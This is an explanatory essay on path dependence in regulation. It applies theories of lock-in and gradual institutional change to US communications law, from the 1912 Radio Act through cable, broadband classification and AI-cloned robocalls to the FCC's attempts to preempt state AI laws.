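# Path dependence in regulation: what happens when an agency built for one technology has to govern another

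## What path dependence means for a regulator

Path dependence in regulation is the tendency of early decisions about a technology to shape what a regulator can do about it decades later, after both the technology and its dangers have changed. American radio is an example. Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the *Titanic* sank, chiefly with ships' wireless telegraphs in mind. Around 1920 companies began broadcasting speech and music to the public, and for several years the 1912 act was the only law the government had for regulating them. When the Secretary of Commerce tried to choose among stations that wanted the same frequencies, judges held that the act gave him no power to do so, and Congress replaced it in 1927.

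Governments tend to create regulators after a technology's first visible harms, and the regulators' laws, powers and working habits then outlast the original problem. This matters again because since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test, advise on or supervise advanced AI, and those bodies are making their early choices now.

### What an agency is and where its powers come from

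A regulatory agency is a public body with legal power over an activity that a legislature does not trust private parties to manage alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Agencies typically write binding rules, grant licences or approvals, inspect, and impose penalties. They rarely have general authority to prevent harm. Their powers come from statute, rules, courts and budget, and any of these can preserve the effects of an old decision.

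The statute is the law that creates the agency or gives it a task. It names a covered object, the thing the agency may regulate, such as a radio transmission, a medical device or personal data. If a new product falls outside the statute's wording, officials may understand the danger and still have no power to regulate the product.

The agency writes rules under the statute to fill in details the legislature left out. These rules are easier to change than statutes, though officials usually have to consult and give reasons first, which can take years. Courts settle disputes over both statutes and rules. A company that objects to a rule can sue, and the judge's interpretation of a phrase then binds officials until a higher court or the legislature overrides it. The budget determines how many people an agency employs and what they know. Changing the law does not by itself give an agency staffed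 by chemists any software engineers.

### Increasing returns

Social scientists have used "path dependence" rather loosely. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) distinguishes two meanings. In the broad sense, earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything and so tells us little. In the narrow sense, which he adopts, each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the benefits of staying grow relative to the benefits of leaving. Economists call this increasing returns. In regulation, this means early choices make some later choices easier and others harder, so the order of events affects the outcome, though changing course can still be possible.

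Pierson explains the mechanism with an example from the economist Brian Arthur. A very large urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. After a second red it holds three reds and one blue, and the chance of a third is 3/4. The chance that the first three draws are all red is therefore

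1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

If the urn never changed, the chance of three reds in a row would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The extra balls double that chance. They also make the four possible results after three draws (no reds, one, two or three) equally likely, and the same holds after any number of draws. When the urn has grown to 100 balls, it is as likely to hold 99 reds as 50.

Almost any final mix is therefore possible, and which one results depends mostly on the luck of the early draws. The first draw moves the share of red from 50% to either 67% or 33%. In an urn of 100 balls, half of them red, the next draw moves it by about half a percentage point. Deliberate interference also has more effect early. Adding one extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%, while adding it when the urn holds 50 of each raises the expected share to only 50.5%. Arthur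 made a similar argument about technology policy, that a given subsidy is more likely to change the outcome if it comes early.

Pierson says the urn is a special case, and he suspects that many social processes have only two likely endings rather than a continuous range. No colour in the urn is better than another, so it can show why order matters but not that anyone ended up with the wrong result. The main objection to path dependence starts from this limitation.

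For a regulator, the extra balls are things like trained reviewers and companies' filing systems. Arthur listed four conditions that produce increasing returns in technology, and the economic historian Douglass North argued that all four hold for institutions too. Suppose an agency adopts a particular laboratory test for a product. It has paid to design the test and write the manuals (set-up costs). Its reviewers get better at reading the results (learning). Insurers and foreign regulators start asking for the same results (coordination). Companies planning products five years ahead design them to pass the test they expect to face (expectations). A new test would now have to be much better than the old one before anyone switched.

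Railways show how strongly the need to coordinate can influence a choice. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, notes that new railways nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured another. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares the codes and channels through which an organisation's members pass information to long-lived capital equipment. An agency's forms, categories and precedents fit that description well because they took years to build and are of little use for anything else.

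### Why politics is prone to it

Pierson's larger claim is that politics is more exposed to all this than markets are. He gives four reasons.

Much of politics depends on collective action. A better law benefits people who did nothing to bring it about, so most of them leave the work to others, and the groups that do organise have a lasting advantage. The political scientist Theda Skocpol counted very large American voluntary associations, most of which had to enrol at least 1% of the population to qualify. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. A trade association that an industry forms to deal with an agency can likewise outlast the original dispute.

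Politics also involves many institutions that are hard to avoid. A company that dislikes its regulator cannot switch to another without leaving the country, whereas an unhappy employee can look for another job. Laws bind even people who dislike them, and people then plan around those laws, learn skills that are useful only under them, and write further laws that refer to them.

People with authority can also use it to gain more, by rewriting the rules in their own favour. A small early advantage can then grow until the losing side stops contesting it and the conflict is no longer visible. In regulation, the obvious candidates are incumbents, the firms or users that already hold a right or a market position under the existing rules and so have good reason to defend them.

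Finally, politics is opaque, so agencies have more trouble than firms in telling when they are wrong. Firms can learn this from prices and profits. The results of an agency's decisions take a long time to appear, have many causes and must be judged against several goals, and people tend to interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. This problem is worse for a safety regulator than for most public bodies, because nobody can identify the accidents it prevented, and most patients whom a blocked treatment would have helped never learn that it existed.

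Reversal is harder in politics too. A bad agency doesn't lose its customers to a rival. Elected officials have short horizons. Pierson recalls that in 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers also often make institutions hard to change on purpose, because they expect their opponents to win office one day. But Pierson allows that a government can sometimes order everybody to switch at once, as Britain did with the metric system, which a market might never have managed. He thinks this works mainly where switching costs little and the only real difficulty is getting people to move together.

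### Four ways an institution changes without collapsing

Agencies still change between crises. Pierson argues that this change stays within bounds until something erodes the forces that hold the path in place. Other political scientists find that account too static. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Beyond Continuity*, classified the common patterns of gradual change, and Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, used four of them in a theory of when each is likely. Their opening example is the British House of Lords, once a chamber of hereditary landowners. It lost powers in 1911, gained life members in 1958 and lost most of its hereditary members around 2000. It became a notable defender of civil liberties without ever being abolished.

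In the theory, change depends on whether defenders of the old arrangement can veto it and on how much discretion officials have in interpreting and enforcing the rules.

| Mode | What happens to the rules | Where it is likely | Regulatory example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Lawmakers remove the old rules and bring in new ones | Weak vetoes, little discretion | Congress ended federal control of air fares and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board at the end of 1984 |
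| Layering | New rules go on top of old ones, which stay in force | Strong vetoes, little discretion | In 1990 Congress added tradable sulphur dioxide permits to the existing emission standards for power plants |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world changes, so their effect changes | Strong vetoes, wide discretion | The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 through 2025 while prices rose by about half |
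| Conversion | The founding rules stay, and people turn the institution to a new purpose | Weak vetoes, wide discretion | The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission got far more out of its weak founding law than Congress had put in |

Strong vetoes favour layering and drift because neither requires amending the old text. The scheme is a rough guide, though. The minimum wage leaves officials no discretion, yet it still drifted, because drift requires only inaction.

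The employment commission is the most encouraging of these cases for anyone working with an old statute. Mahoney and Thelen take it from a study by Robert Lieberman. The provision of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that created the commission nearly failed in Congress, and the version that passed was weak more or less by design. Its staff then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly, which led to one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This took willing officials, organised allies outside the agency, and judges who agreed, whereas the Secretary of Commerce who tried to stretch the radio law in the 1920s did not have the judges' support.

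Drift is the mode of change that matters most when a technology is moving fast, and it is easy to mistake for an accident. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) defined it as a change in a policy's effect without significant change in its structure. Hacker studied American social programmes, whose formal rules survived decades of attack while the programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Some of this drift was inadvertent, but he argued that much of it was strategic, because opponents who could not repeal a programme could still block attempts to update it. A company that benefits from a gap in an old safety law can likewise keep its advantage by blocking updates, without having to repeal anything.

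Galvin and Hacker studied drift in four American cases, including labour law, and found that it also creates new interests and alliances, which respond to the disruption and are heavily constrained by it. Reformers who arrive twenty years late face the original opponents and everyone who has since built something that relies on the gap in the rules.

Scholars still disagree about how much weight to give inertia and how much to give gradual change. In *When do institutions “bite”?*, Capoccia objects that path dependence leaves change to outside shocks, while theories of gradual change make institutions look so pliable that it is hard to see what they do. He gives two reasons why defenders of an arrangement can hold out, and both fit regulators closely. If defenders control the timing of reform, they can delay until the public has lost interest and the coalition for change has dispersed. And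 if the categories in a rule have become the accepted way of thinking about a subject, people who try to reinterpret the rule meet disapproval as well as legal argument. Legal definitions may last partly for that second reason, after a generation of lawyers has learned to see the field through them.

### The objection: most of this may be harmless

All of the above could be true without mattering much. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, observed that anything durable depends on its past. People inherit buildings, languages, customs and laws. This is grounds for criticism only if somebody passed over a better alternative that they knew about and could have had. Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees so that readers would not accept the serious claim just because the trivial one is plausible.

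- **First degree.** An early choice has lasting effects and does no harm. A person parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life. A regulator's version might be a choice between two equally good formats for accident reports.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. People regret it, and it is costly to undo. Liebowitz and Margolis still decline to call it inefficient, because nobody had the knowledge to choose better.
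- **Third degree.** Somebody knew, or could have found out, that a feasible alternative would bring more benefit than cost, and the worse path won anyway. They call this kind of error remediable, and it is the only kind they count as a failure.

Their worked example is the contest between two home video formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS. If the two were equally good and VHS won by luck, that is first degree. If Betamax later proved better in ways that early buyers could not foresee, it is second degree. If buyers knew all along that Betamax was better, or know today that switching would repay its cost, but stay with VHS anyway, it is third degree. By their account, the real history was neither second nor third degree. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but buyers came to prefer VHS machines, which recorded for longer, and by 1984 every manufacturer except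 Sony had adopted VHS.

They also argue that third-degree cases should be rare, because when someone knows of a better path, someone can usually profit by getting people onto it. In a numerical example of Arthur's, the first adopter of technology A gains 10 and the first adopter of B gains only 4, but B becomes the better choice once more than thirty have adopted it. Without intervention, each newcomer picks A and the group misses the better outcome. But if someone owns B, through a patent for instance, the owner can pay the first few to adopt it and recover the money from later adopters.

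The core of Pierson's reply is that this argument requires an owner, and nobody owns a statute. No investor can patent a better licensing system or raise capital against its future benefits, and the politician who bears the burden of the switch will probably have left office when the benefits arrive. The critics Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) reported no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but added, "In nonmarket contexts less is known." On theory alone, then, remediable error looks more likely in an agency than in the market for video recorders.

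Some of the objection still holds. Liebowitz and Margolis want a critic to name a specific alternative whose benefits exceed its costs, including the administrative cost of switching to it. They also accept that changing an institution sometimes costs so much that keeping an inferior one is the right decision. A critic must therefore do more than show that an old law looks worse than one drafted from scratch today. Pierson accepts this as a fair standard for policy advice, but he thinks it is too narrow to explain why societies end up where they do.

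Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which a known better arrangement is available but the cost of switching keeps the old one in place. If the total cost of switching exceeds the total benefit, Liebowitz and Margolis are right and nothing has gone wrong. The troubling cases are those where the total benefit is larger, but the few people able to make the switch, such as a legislator two years from an election or the head of a review office, would bear the cost now and see little of the benefit.

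The degree of path dependence can also change with time. A choice that nobody could have faulted when the statute passed becomes a remediable error once evidence shows the problem, a feasible alternative exists, and the people in charge leave things as they are. So an agency's founders may deserve no blame for a rule that their successors deserve much blame for keeping.

### Four questions for any agency

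The objection gives the study of an old regulator some discipline. Four questions cover most of what one needs to know.

1. **What technology and what harm did the lawmakers have in mind?** The answer usually explains the covered object and the powers that came with it. Rules that look arbitrary later often fitted the first problem well.
2. **What carried over when the technology changed?** It may be a definition, a right in the hands of early users, a method of approval, a court ruling or simply a staff with a certain training. These differ in how hard they are to undo, and in who will defend them.
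3. **What happened as the technology grew more powerful?** Here the four modes are useful. Officials may have stretched the old rules, lawmakers may have added new ones or started again, or everyone may have left the rules alone while their effect shifted.
4. **Did anyone know of a better option, and could they have had it?** Good evidence is a bill that failed, a dissent from inside the agency, an expert report from the time, or another country that took the other route. Hindsight alone does not count. The date matters too, because the charge of lock-in can only run from the point at which the better option was both known and within reach.

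Question four separates bad luck from failure but does not define success. An agency has adapted well if its rules cover serious new harms and do not block useful technology for reasons that no longer hold, and if someone corrects errors within years rather than decades.

These criteria can conflict, so applying them takes judgement. A regulator that stretches an old definition to cover a new danger will often catch harmless products too, while one that waits for certainty may avoid blocking useful products but miss the harm. The criteria include a limit of years because legislatures rarely regulate a new technology well at the first attempt, so it is fairer to judge them by how quickly they correct mistakes than by their foresight. By that measure, the radio law of 1912 does better than its reputation. It suited broadcasting poorly almost from the start, but Congress replaced it about seven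 years after regular broadcasts began.

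## Legal definitions that decide what an agency covers: US communications law

Congress replaced the 1912 radio law because judges would not let officials read more into it than its drafters had written. Similar disputes have since arisen over cable television, broadband and now AI, and they tend to follow the same course.

A statute attaches a set of powers and duties to whatever it covers. Some years later, companies start selling something its drafters had never seen. Officials who want to deal with the new product argue that it belongs in the nearest existing category. A company that would have to obey then sues, and a court decides whether the statute's words cover the product. If the court decides they do, the agency gets the whole set of powers and duties, including those that make little sense for the product. If not, the agency gets none of them, and the problem goes back to a legislature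 that may have other priorities.

A stretch that succeeds is a case of conversion. One that fails leaves the rules to drift until somebody amends them.

### Radio: the definition fitted and the powers did not

The 1912 act required a federal licence for radio communication across state lines, and it defined radio communication as telegraphy or telephony without a connecting wire. That definition covered a concert from a broadcasting station. But the act gave the Secretary of Commerce no power to refuse a licence to any American citizen or company that applied. Attorney General George Wickersham advised the department of this within months of the act's passage.

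Many ship stations could share a wavelength by taking turns, because each operator tapped out a short message and then went quiet. A broadcaster transmitted for hours and needed a wavelength to itself, at least within range of its listeners.

Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, tried to ration wavelengths anyway. His first defeat was over Intercity Radio, a telegraph company that sent point-to-point messages from New York. Hoover refused to renew its licence because he could find no wavelength on which it would not interfere with other stations. In February 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington held that he had to issue the licence, though he could pick the wavelength likely to cause the least interference.

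More than 500 broadcasting stations were on the air by then. Hoover went on assigning them wavelengths and hours, and for three years this worked, mainly because the larger stations wanted it to. He called a national radio conference every year from 1922 to 1925, and the industry largely accepted the results. Then Zenith, a radio manufacturer in Chicago, objected to a licence that let its station transmit for two hours each Thursday night, on a wavelength it shared with a General Electric station in Denver. Zenith moved to a wavelength that Hoover's department had left free for Canadian stations, and the government prosecuted. In April 1926 a federal judge in Chicago, James Wilkerson, ruled that Zenith had committed no offence, because Congress had not given the Secretary power to impose such limits. The ruling took away Hoover's power to choose a station's wavelength, which the Washington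 court had left him.

Instead of appealing, Hoover asked the Justice Department for its opinion. It went against him in July 1926, and he stopped trying to regulate radio. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court said that almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next seven months and used any frequency they liked, while existing stations changed frequency and raised their power at will. President Coolidge signed a new Radio Act on February 23, 1927, which gave a Federal Radio Commission the power to refuse a licence.

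Hoover had known since 1922 that he needed more legal authority over radio, and his first conference asked Congress for it that year. A bill by Representative Wallace White passed the House in January 1923 but died in the Senate. So about four years of the delay look like remediable error. It took interference that ordinary listeners could hear to end it.

### Cable television: a power that nobody had written down

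The Communications Act of 1934 put radio and telephones under one agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but set separate rules for each. Telephone companies were common carriers, which had to serve every customer on reasonable and equal terms. Congress took those duties largely from its 1887 law on railways. Broadcasters needed licences and had to serve the public interest. A general clause gave the FCC authority over all interstate communication by wire or radio, without listing what the agency could do with that authority.

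Cable television fitted neither category. From the late 1940s, operators in towns with poor reception put up tall aerials and ran wires to people's homes. In 1959 the FCC concluded that it had no power over these systems. They were not common carriers, because the operator, not the customer, chose the programmes, and they were not broadcasters, because the programmes travelled by wire. The agency asked Congress for a law, but in 1960 the Senate sent a bill back to committee by a single vote.

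Broadcasters kept complaining that cable was taking their audiences, and the FCC changed its mind. In 1962 it began to refuse or restrict the microwave licences that some cable operators needed to bring in distant signals, and by 1966 it had claimed power over every cable system. Operators had to carry local stations and could not show an outside programme on the same day a local station did. In the 100 largest markets, they could not bring in distant stations without a hearing.

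A San Diego cable operator that imported Los Angeles stations challenged the FCC's authority over cable and lost in the Supreme Court. *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968) held that the general clause of the Communications Act of 1934 let the FCC regulate cable where this was "reasonably ancillary" to its work on broadcasting, a power the Act did not state explicitly. Four years later, the court voted five to four to let the FCC require larger cable systems to produce their own programmes, though Chief Justice Burger, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the rule strained the outer limits of the agency's authority.

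The FCC then ordered larger cable systems to set aside channels for the public, schools, local governments and anyone who wanted to lease one. The Supreme Court struck down these rules in *FCC v. Midwest Video* (1979) because they made cable operators common carriers. The 1934 act barred the FCC from treating broadcasters that way, and the same limit applied to cable because the FCC's power over cable derived from its power over broadcasting. In 1984, Congress added a part on cable to the act, a clear case of layering.

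The FCC won most of these cases, but it is hard to call the result good adaptation. The agency was trying to prevent harm to incumbents. Its distant-signal rules kept cable out of most big cities for years, and it repealed them in 1980 after its own economic study found that imported signals did broadcasters little damage. Relying on an implied power also let everyone put off deciding what cable regulation was for, and Congress took sixteen years after the 1968 ruling to answer that question.

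### Broadband: one pair of definitions, four readings

Congress last rewrote US communications law in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, when most Americans who went online dialled up over a telephone line. The Act defined two kinds of service. A *telecommunications service* offers the public, for a fee, the transmission of information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An *information service* offers a capability for storing, retrieving, processing or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications". The distinction goes back to a 1980 FCC decision that separated basic transmission from "enhanced" computer services so that the agency could regulate telephone networks without regulating data processing.

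Dial-up fitted this distinction well, because the telephone company sold the line and a separate firm, such as America Online, sold what came over it. A cable company selling broadband does both. The choice of category matters because telecommunications services carry the common-carrier duties in Title II, the telephone part of the act, while information services carry almost no duties.

Both readings are defensible. The network delivers the page a customer requests unaltered, which looks like transmission. But the provider also looks up the page's address in a directory and may keep copies of popular pages nearby, which looks like storing and retrieving information. Justice Scalia thought the first reading was obviously right. He compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that claims not to offer delivery because it sells only pizza that arrives at the door.

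| FCC decision | Reading of home broadband | Practical effect | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable broadband) | Information service | No common-carrier duties | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Providers may not block or slow lawful traffic, or take payment to speed it up | Appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | Those bans end; providers must disclose their practices | The same court upheld most of it in 2019 |
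| 2024 | Telecommunications service | The bans return | Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |

The relevant words in the statute did not change between 2002 and 2024, but the FCC's majority did. The last three decisions each passed three to two along party lines.

The agency had also tried to impose the bans without changing the category. In 2007 Comcast was found to be interfering with customers who used BitTorrent, a file-sharing program, and the FCC ordered it to stop, relying on the implied power from the cable cases. An appeals court threw out the order in 2010. A second attempt failed in 2014 because the judges thought the bans amounted to common-carrier duties, which the FCC could not impose on an information service. Title II was the only option left, and the FCC used it in 2015. It then had to waive 27 of the law's provisions, because much of a law written for telephone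 monopolies made no sense for internet providers.

### Why the courts allowed this, and why they stopped

Judges could uphold both readings because of a doctrine named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about air pollution permits. Under it, a court first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the words differently.

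*Brand X* (2005), the case on the 2002 broadband ruling, extended the agency's power to depart from past interpretations of the statute. An appeals court in California had decided in 2000 that cable broadband included a telecommunications service, and that precedent would normally have bound later panels of the same court. The Supreme Court held that a court's earlier reading defeats an agency's later one only if the court had found the statute unambiguous, and that an agency's change of mind is not in itself a reason to reject its new view. Each new majority at the agency could therefore reinterpret the statute where it was ambiguous.

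The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), a case herring fishermen brought over a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves the best reading of a statute. They may give weight to an agency's experience, but they may not defer to its reading just because the statute is ambiguous.

The dispute over this is partly about technology. Justice Kagan argued in her dissent that Congress cannot foresee every question and would rather have experts than judges fill the gaps. At the hearing, she had used AI as her example of a subject on which legislators can't see far ahead. Chief Justice Roberts replied for the majority that interpreting law is the job of judges, and that people could not plan under a doctrine that let agencies keep changing their reading of it. Broadband is about the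 best evidence for his second point. Under the ruling, Congress can still keep agencies flexible by expressly giving an agency the job of defining a term, or by using words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" that leave room for judgement. In 1996, it did neither clearly enough for broadband.

The FCC issued its 2024 order two months before *Loper Bright*. Industry groups sued in several courts, and a lottery sent the case to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. On January 2, 2025, the court held that broadband providers offer an information service because, at the very least, they give customers the capability to retrieve information that others hold. Under *Loper Bright*, it owed the FCC's view no deference. The advocacy groups defending the order decided in August 2025 not to take the case to the Supreme Court, so the classification stands until Congress or the Court changes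 it.

Informed people disagree about whether Title II was right for broadband, so it is hard to say that the country stayed with a worse arrangement. But a known alternative would have avoided the question. In January 2015 Republican leaders in Congress circulated a draft that banned blocking, slowing and paid priority by statute while keeping broadband an information service. The Democratic bill that passed the House in 2019 had the same bans but put broadband back under Title II. Both parties had drafted the same rules of conduct but could not agree on the category, partly because it determined what else the FCC could do later. A deal might well have been easier if the 1996 act had contained no such categories.

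Taking broadband out of the telecommunications category also weakened the FCC's power to block state rules, which its deregulators did not want. The 2018 decision tried to stop states from passing their own broadband rules, but the appeals court in Washington struck that part down in 2019, because an agency that has disclaimed power over a service cannot use that power to override the states. In 2024 another appeals court let New York require providers to offer poor households a connection for $15 a month, for much the same reason.

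### Cloned voices and a law from 1991

In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters got phone calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to suggest they save their votes for November. The FCC had a law that seemed to apply, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It prohibits most calls to cellphones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Congress wrote the law with telemarketers' tape machines in mind and did not define "artificial".

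On February 8, eighteen days after the calls, the commissioners ruled unanimously that a voice made with AI is an artificial voice. They could act quickly partly because the agency happened to have opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November. The ruling confirmed that an existing duty applied, so no company could say it needed time to adjust.

Officials have also tried to apply other terms in the same 1991 act to newer technology. The FCC treats text messages as calls, as the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* explains, although nobody sent a text message until 1992. That reading has mostly held. The FCC had less success with the definition of an autodialler, which the act describes as equipment that uses "a random or sequential number generator", as telemarketers' machines did at the time. Companies later switched to dialling from stored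 lists of customers, and from 2003 the FCC tried to keep such systems within the definition. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a case about security alerts that Facebook texted to a man with no Facebook account, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a system without such a generator is not an autodialler. The difference seems to be that "artificial voice" describes what the person answering the phone hears, while the autodialler definition describes the inside of a machine. The voices are still artificial even though the technology has changed since 1991, whereas engineers stopped building the kind of dialler the act describes.

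Officials and petitioners are still considering what counts as an autodialler. In *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), FCC staff invited views on a request to rule that a texting system qualifies when a person's only role is to click "send" thousands of times an hour.

Enforcement over the New Hampshire calls did not depend much on the new ruling. The FCC fined the political consultant responsible, Steve Kramer, $6 million under a different law, which prohibits callers from faking the number they appear to call from. A jury acquitted him of criminal voter suppression, but he faced civil damages under federal law, according to Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*. Courts have meanwhile given less weight to FCC interpretations generally. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (June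 2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges hearing private lawsuits under the 1991 act need not follow the FCC's reading of it. The case concerned faxes, but the holding applies equally to voice calls. Judges hearing private lawsuits over AI calls must now decide independently whether a cloned voice is artificial. That question should be easy, but the FCC can no longer settle it for every court.

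The more serious threat to the ruling came from the exemptions. On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let any caller use a recorded or AI-generated voice for non-commercial political calls to cellphones without consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions the group offered: at most three calls to a line in thirty days, an automatic way to opt out, and a do-not-call list. The group took these conditions from the landline rules, under which such calls have needed no consent since a 1992 FCC order. It also cited the FCC's exemptions for calls about parcel deliveries.

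In 1991 Congress set stricter rules for calls to cellphones than to landlines, partly because cellphone owners then paid for incoming calls. Few do now, so Club for Growth could argue, with some justification, that the rules are out of date. But most people now carry their phones everywhere, which can also support keeping the rules. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the FCC that an unwanted call to a cellphone intrudes just as much when it is political, if not more. Swenson reported that Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, warned of "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The Club answered that the Constitution protects political speech and that the calls could reach voters in more languages.

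Comments closed on October 19, fifteen days before the midterm elections, and the request was still pending on October 20. If the FCC grants it, the 2024 definition will not change, but the kind of call that prompted the ruling will no longer need the listener's consent. Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply.

### Can the FCC set rules for AI models?

The robocall ruling covers phone calls that use AI. Since 2025 the Trump administration has wanted the FCC to go much further and override state laws on AI itself. There have been two moves toward this, which news reports often treat as one.

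In September 2025 the FCC issued two notices, one on wireless networks and one on wired ones, asking whether state AI laws were getting in the way of telecommunications. In the wireless notice, the agency was unusually open in asking what its powers might be. It invited the public to "provide legal theories" for overriding state AI laws, according to *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025), a briefing from the law firm HWG LLP.

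The second was Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, and which directs several agencies to act against state AI laws. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), it instructed the FCC to "initiate a proceeding" on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The FCC was to do so within 90 days of the Commerce Department naming the state laws it considered too onerous. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said in a statement in Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards* that the agency "welcomes" the direction. Six days after the signing, he told senators he would be "open-minded" about it, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025).

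Carr's legal case rests on section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996 to stop states from protecting local telephone monopolies. It overrides state laws that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* quotes him describing it as a power to step in when a state prohibits "modern infrastructure". In Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025), he said more modestly that states might regulate some portion of AI services too heavily and that the FCC might help there. PYMNTS reported that companies have asked for more, urging the FCC in filings to interpret section 253 as a broad power over state AI requirements.

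A narrow version of this argument is reasonable, because telephone companies use AI to manage their networks, and a state law that made that impossible might in effect prohibit a service. The FCC also has a precedent in cable, which it regulated for sixteen years under a power it inferred from a general clause. It has since used the same implied power to override state regulation of some internet telephone services.

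The fullest case against preemption is *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that supported the 2024 broadband rules and so dislikes the FCC's current position. The paper starts from the principle in the broadband cases that an agency can override the states only where it has power to regulate. Section 253 protects telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. The phrase "modern infrastructure" does not appear in the section. The FCC's implied power doesn't help either, because in 2005 an appeals court refused to let the agency use it to regulate what television sets do with a programme after they receive it, and an AI model is at least as far removed from transmission. The other provisions the FCC might rely on concern telephone rates, cable franchises and the siting of antennas.

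Public Knowledge goes further and argues that AI is not even an information service. It reasons that such a service must reach users "via telecommunications", and that broadband is no longer a telecommunications service after the Sixth Circuit's ruling. This is probably wrong. The act distinguishes telecommunications, the bare transmission, from a telecommunications service, the offer of transmission to the public, and in *Brand X* the Supreme Court accepted that a company can use the first without selling the second. But even if AI is an information service, the FCC has almost no direct power over such services.

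State attorneys general made a similar objection in comments that the California Attorney General published. They added that the FCC's question was too vague to give states fair notice of which laws were at risk.

A simpler problem with the executive order is that a president can tell an agency to use its powers but can't enlarge them. Even on Carr's reading, Section 253 lets the FCC remove state laws but not require AI developers to report anything. To set a federal disclosure standard, the FCC would need a provision that lets it give orders to companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which run no telephone network and hold no broadcast licence for their models. No one has pointed to a convincing one. Since *Loper Bright*, the FCC would also have to persuade a court that its reading of the provision is the best one. Before that 2024 decision, a reasonable reading might have been enough.

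Public Knowledge points out the irony that a Republican FCC itself closed off the most promising route. In its 2018 broadband order, the agency disclaimed power over internet services. It also interpreted a provision on promoting advanced networks as only a statement of policy, though an earlier FCC had treated it as a source of authority.

A year on, the instruction appears to have produced very little. The comment period on the wired-network notice closed on December 17, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission closed consultation in inquiry on provisions concerning preemption*. On November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the year's federal attempts to override state AI laws. The list included the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed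 statement by the Federal Trade Commission, but no FCC standard. The omission doesn't rule out preparatory work inside the agency, but an adopted standard would have belonged at the top of the list. The initiative has moved to Congress, where the proposed FRONTIER Act would limit state rules on developers' risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, much the same ground the FCC's standard was to cover.

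### How the stretches came out

| What officials tried to cover | Old words | Result | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting, by rationing wavelengths | Licensing power of 1912 | Failed, 1923 and 1926 | About six years from Hoover's first refusal to the new act |
| Cable television | General clause of 1934 | Held in 1968 and 1972, failed in part in 1979 | 22 years from first restrictions to statute |
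| Home broadband as a common carrier | "Telecommunications service", 1996 | Held in 2016, failed in 2025 | Nearly 23 years from the 2002 ruling |
| List-based diallers | "Random or sequential number generator", 1991 | Failed, 2021 | 18 years |
| Cloned voices | "Artificial voice", 1991 | Has held so far | 18 days to the ruling; exemption for political calls pending in October 2026 |
| AI models | Section 253, 1996 | No FCC standard yet | Open |

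By the four questions, the harms that each law was first written to address explain nearly all the odd boundaries. Those harms were ships crowding each other's signals, telephone companies abusing a monopoly, and machines calling people at dinner with recorded messages. In each case the legal category carried over to the new technology along with its powers, so a technology could fit the definition well and the result could still be bad, as it was for Hoover.

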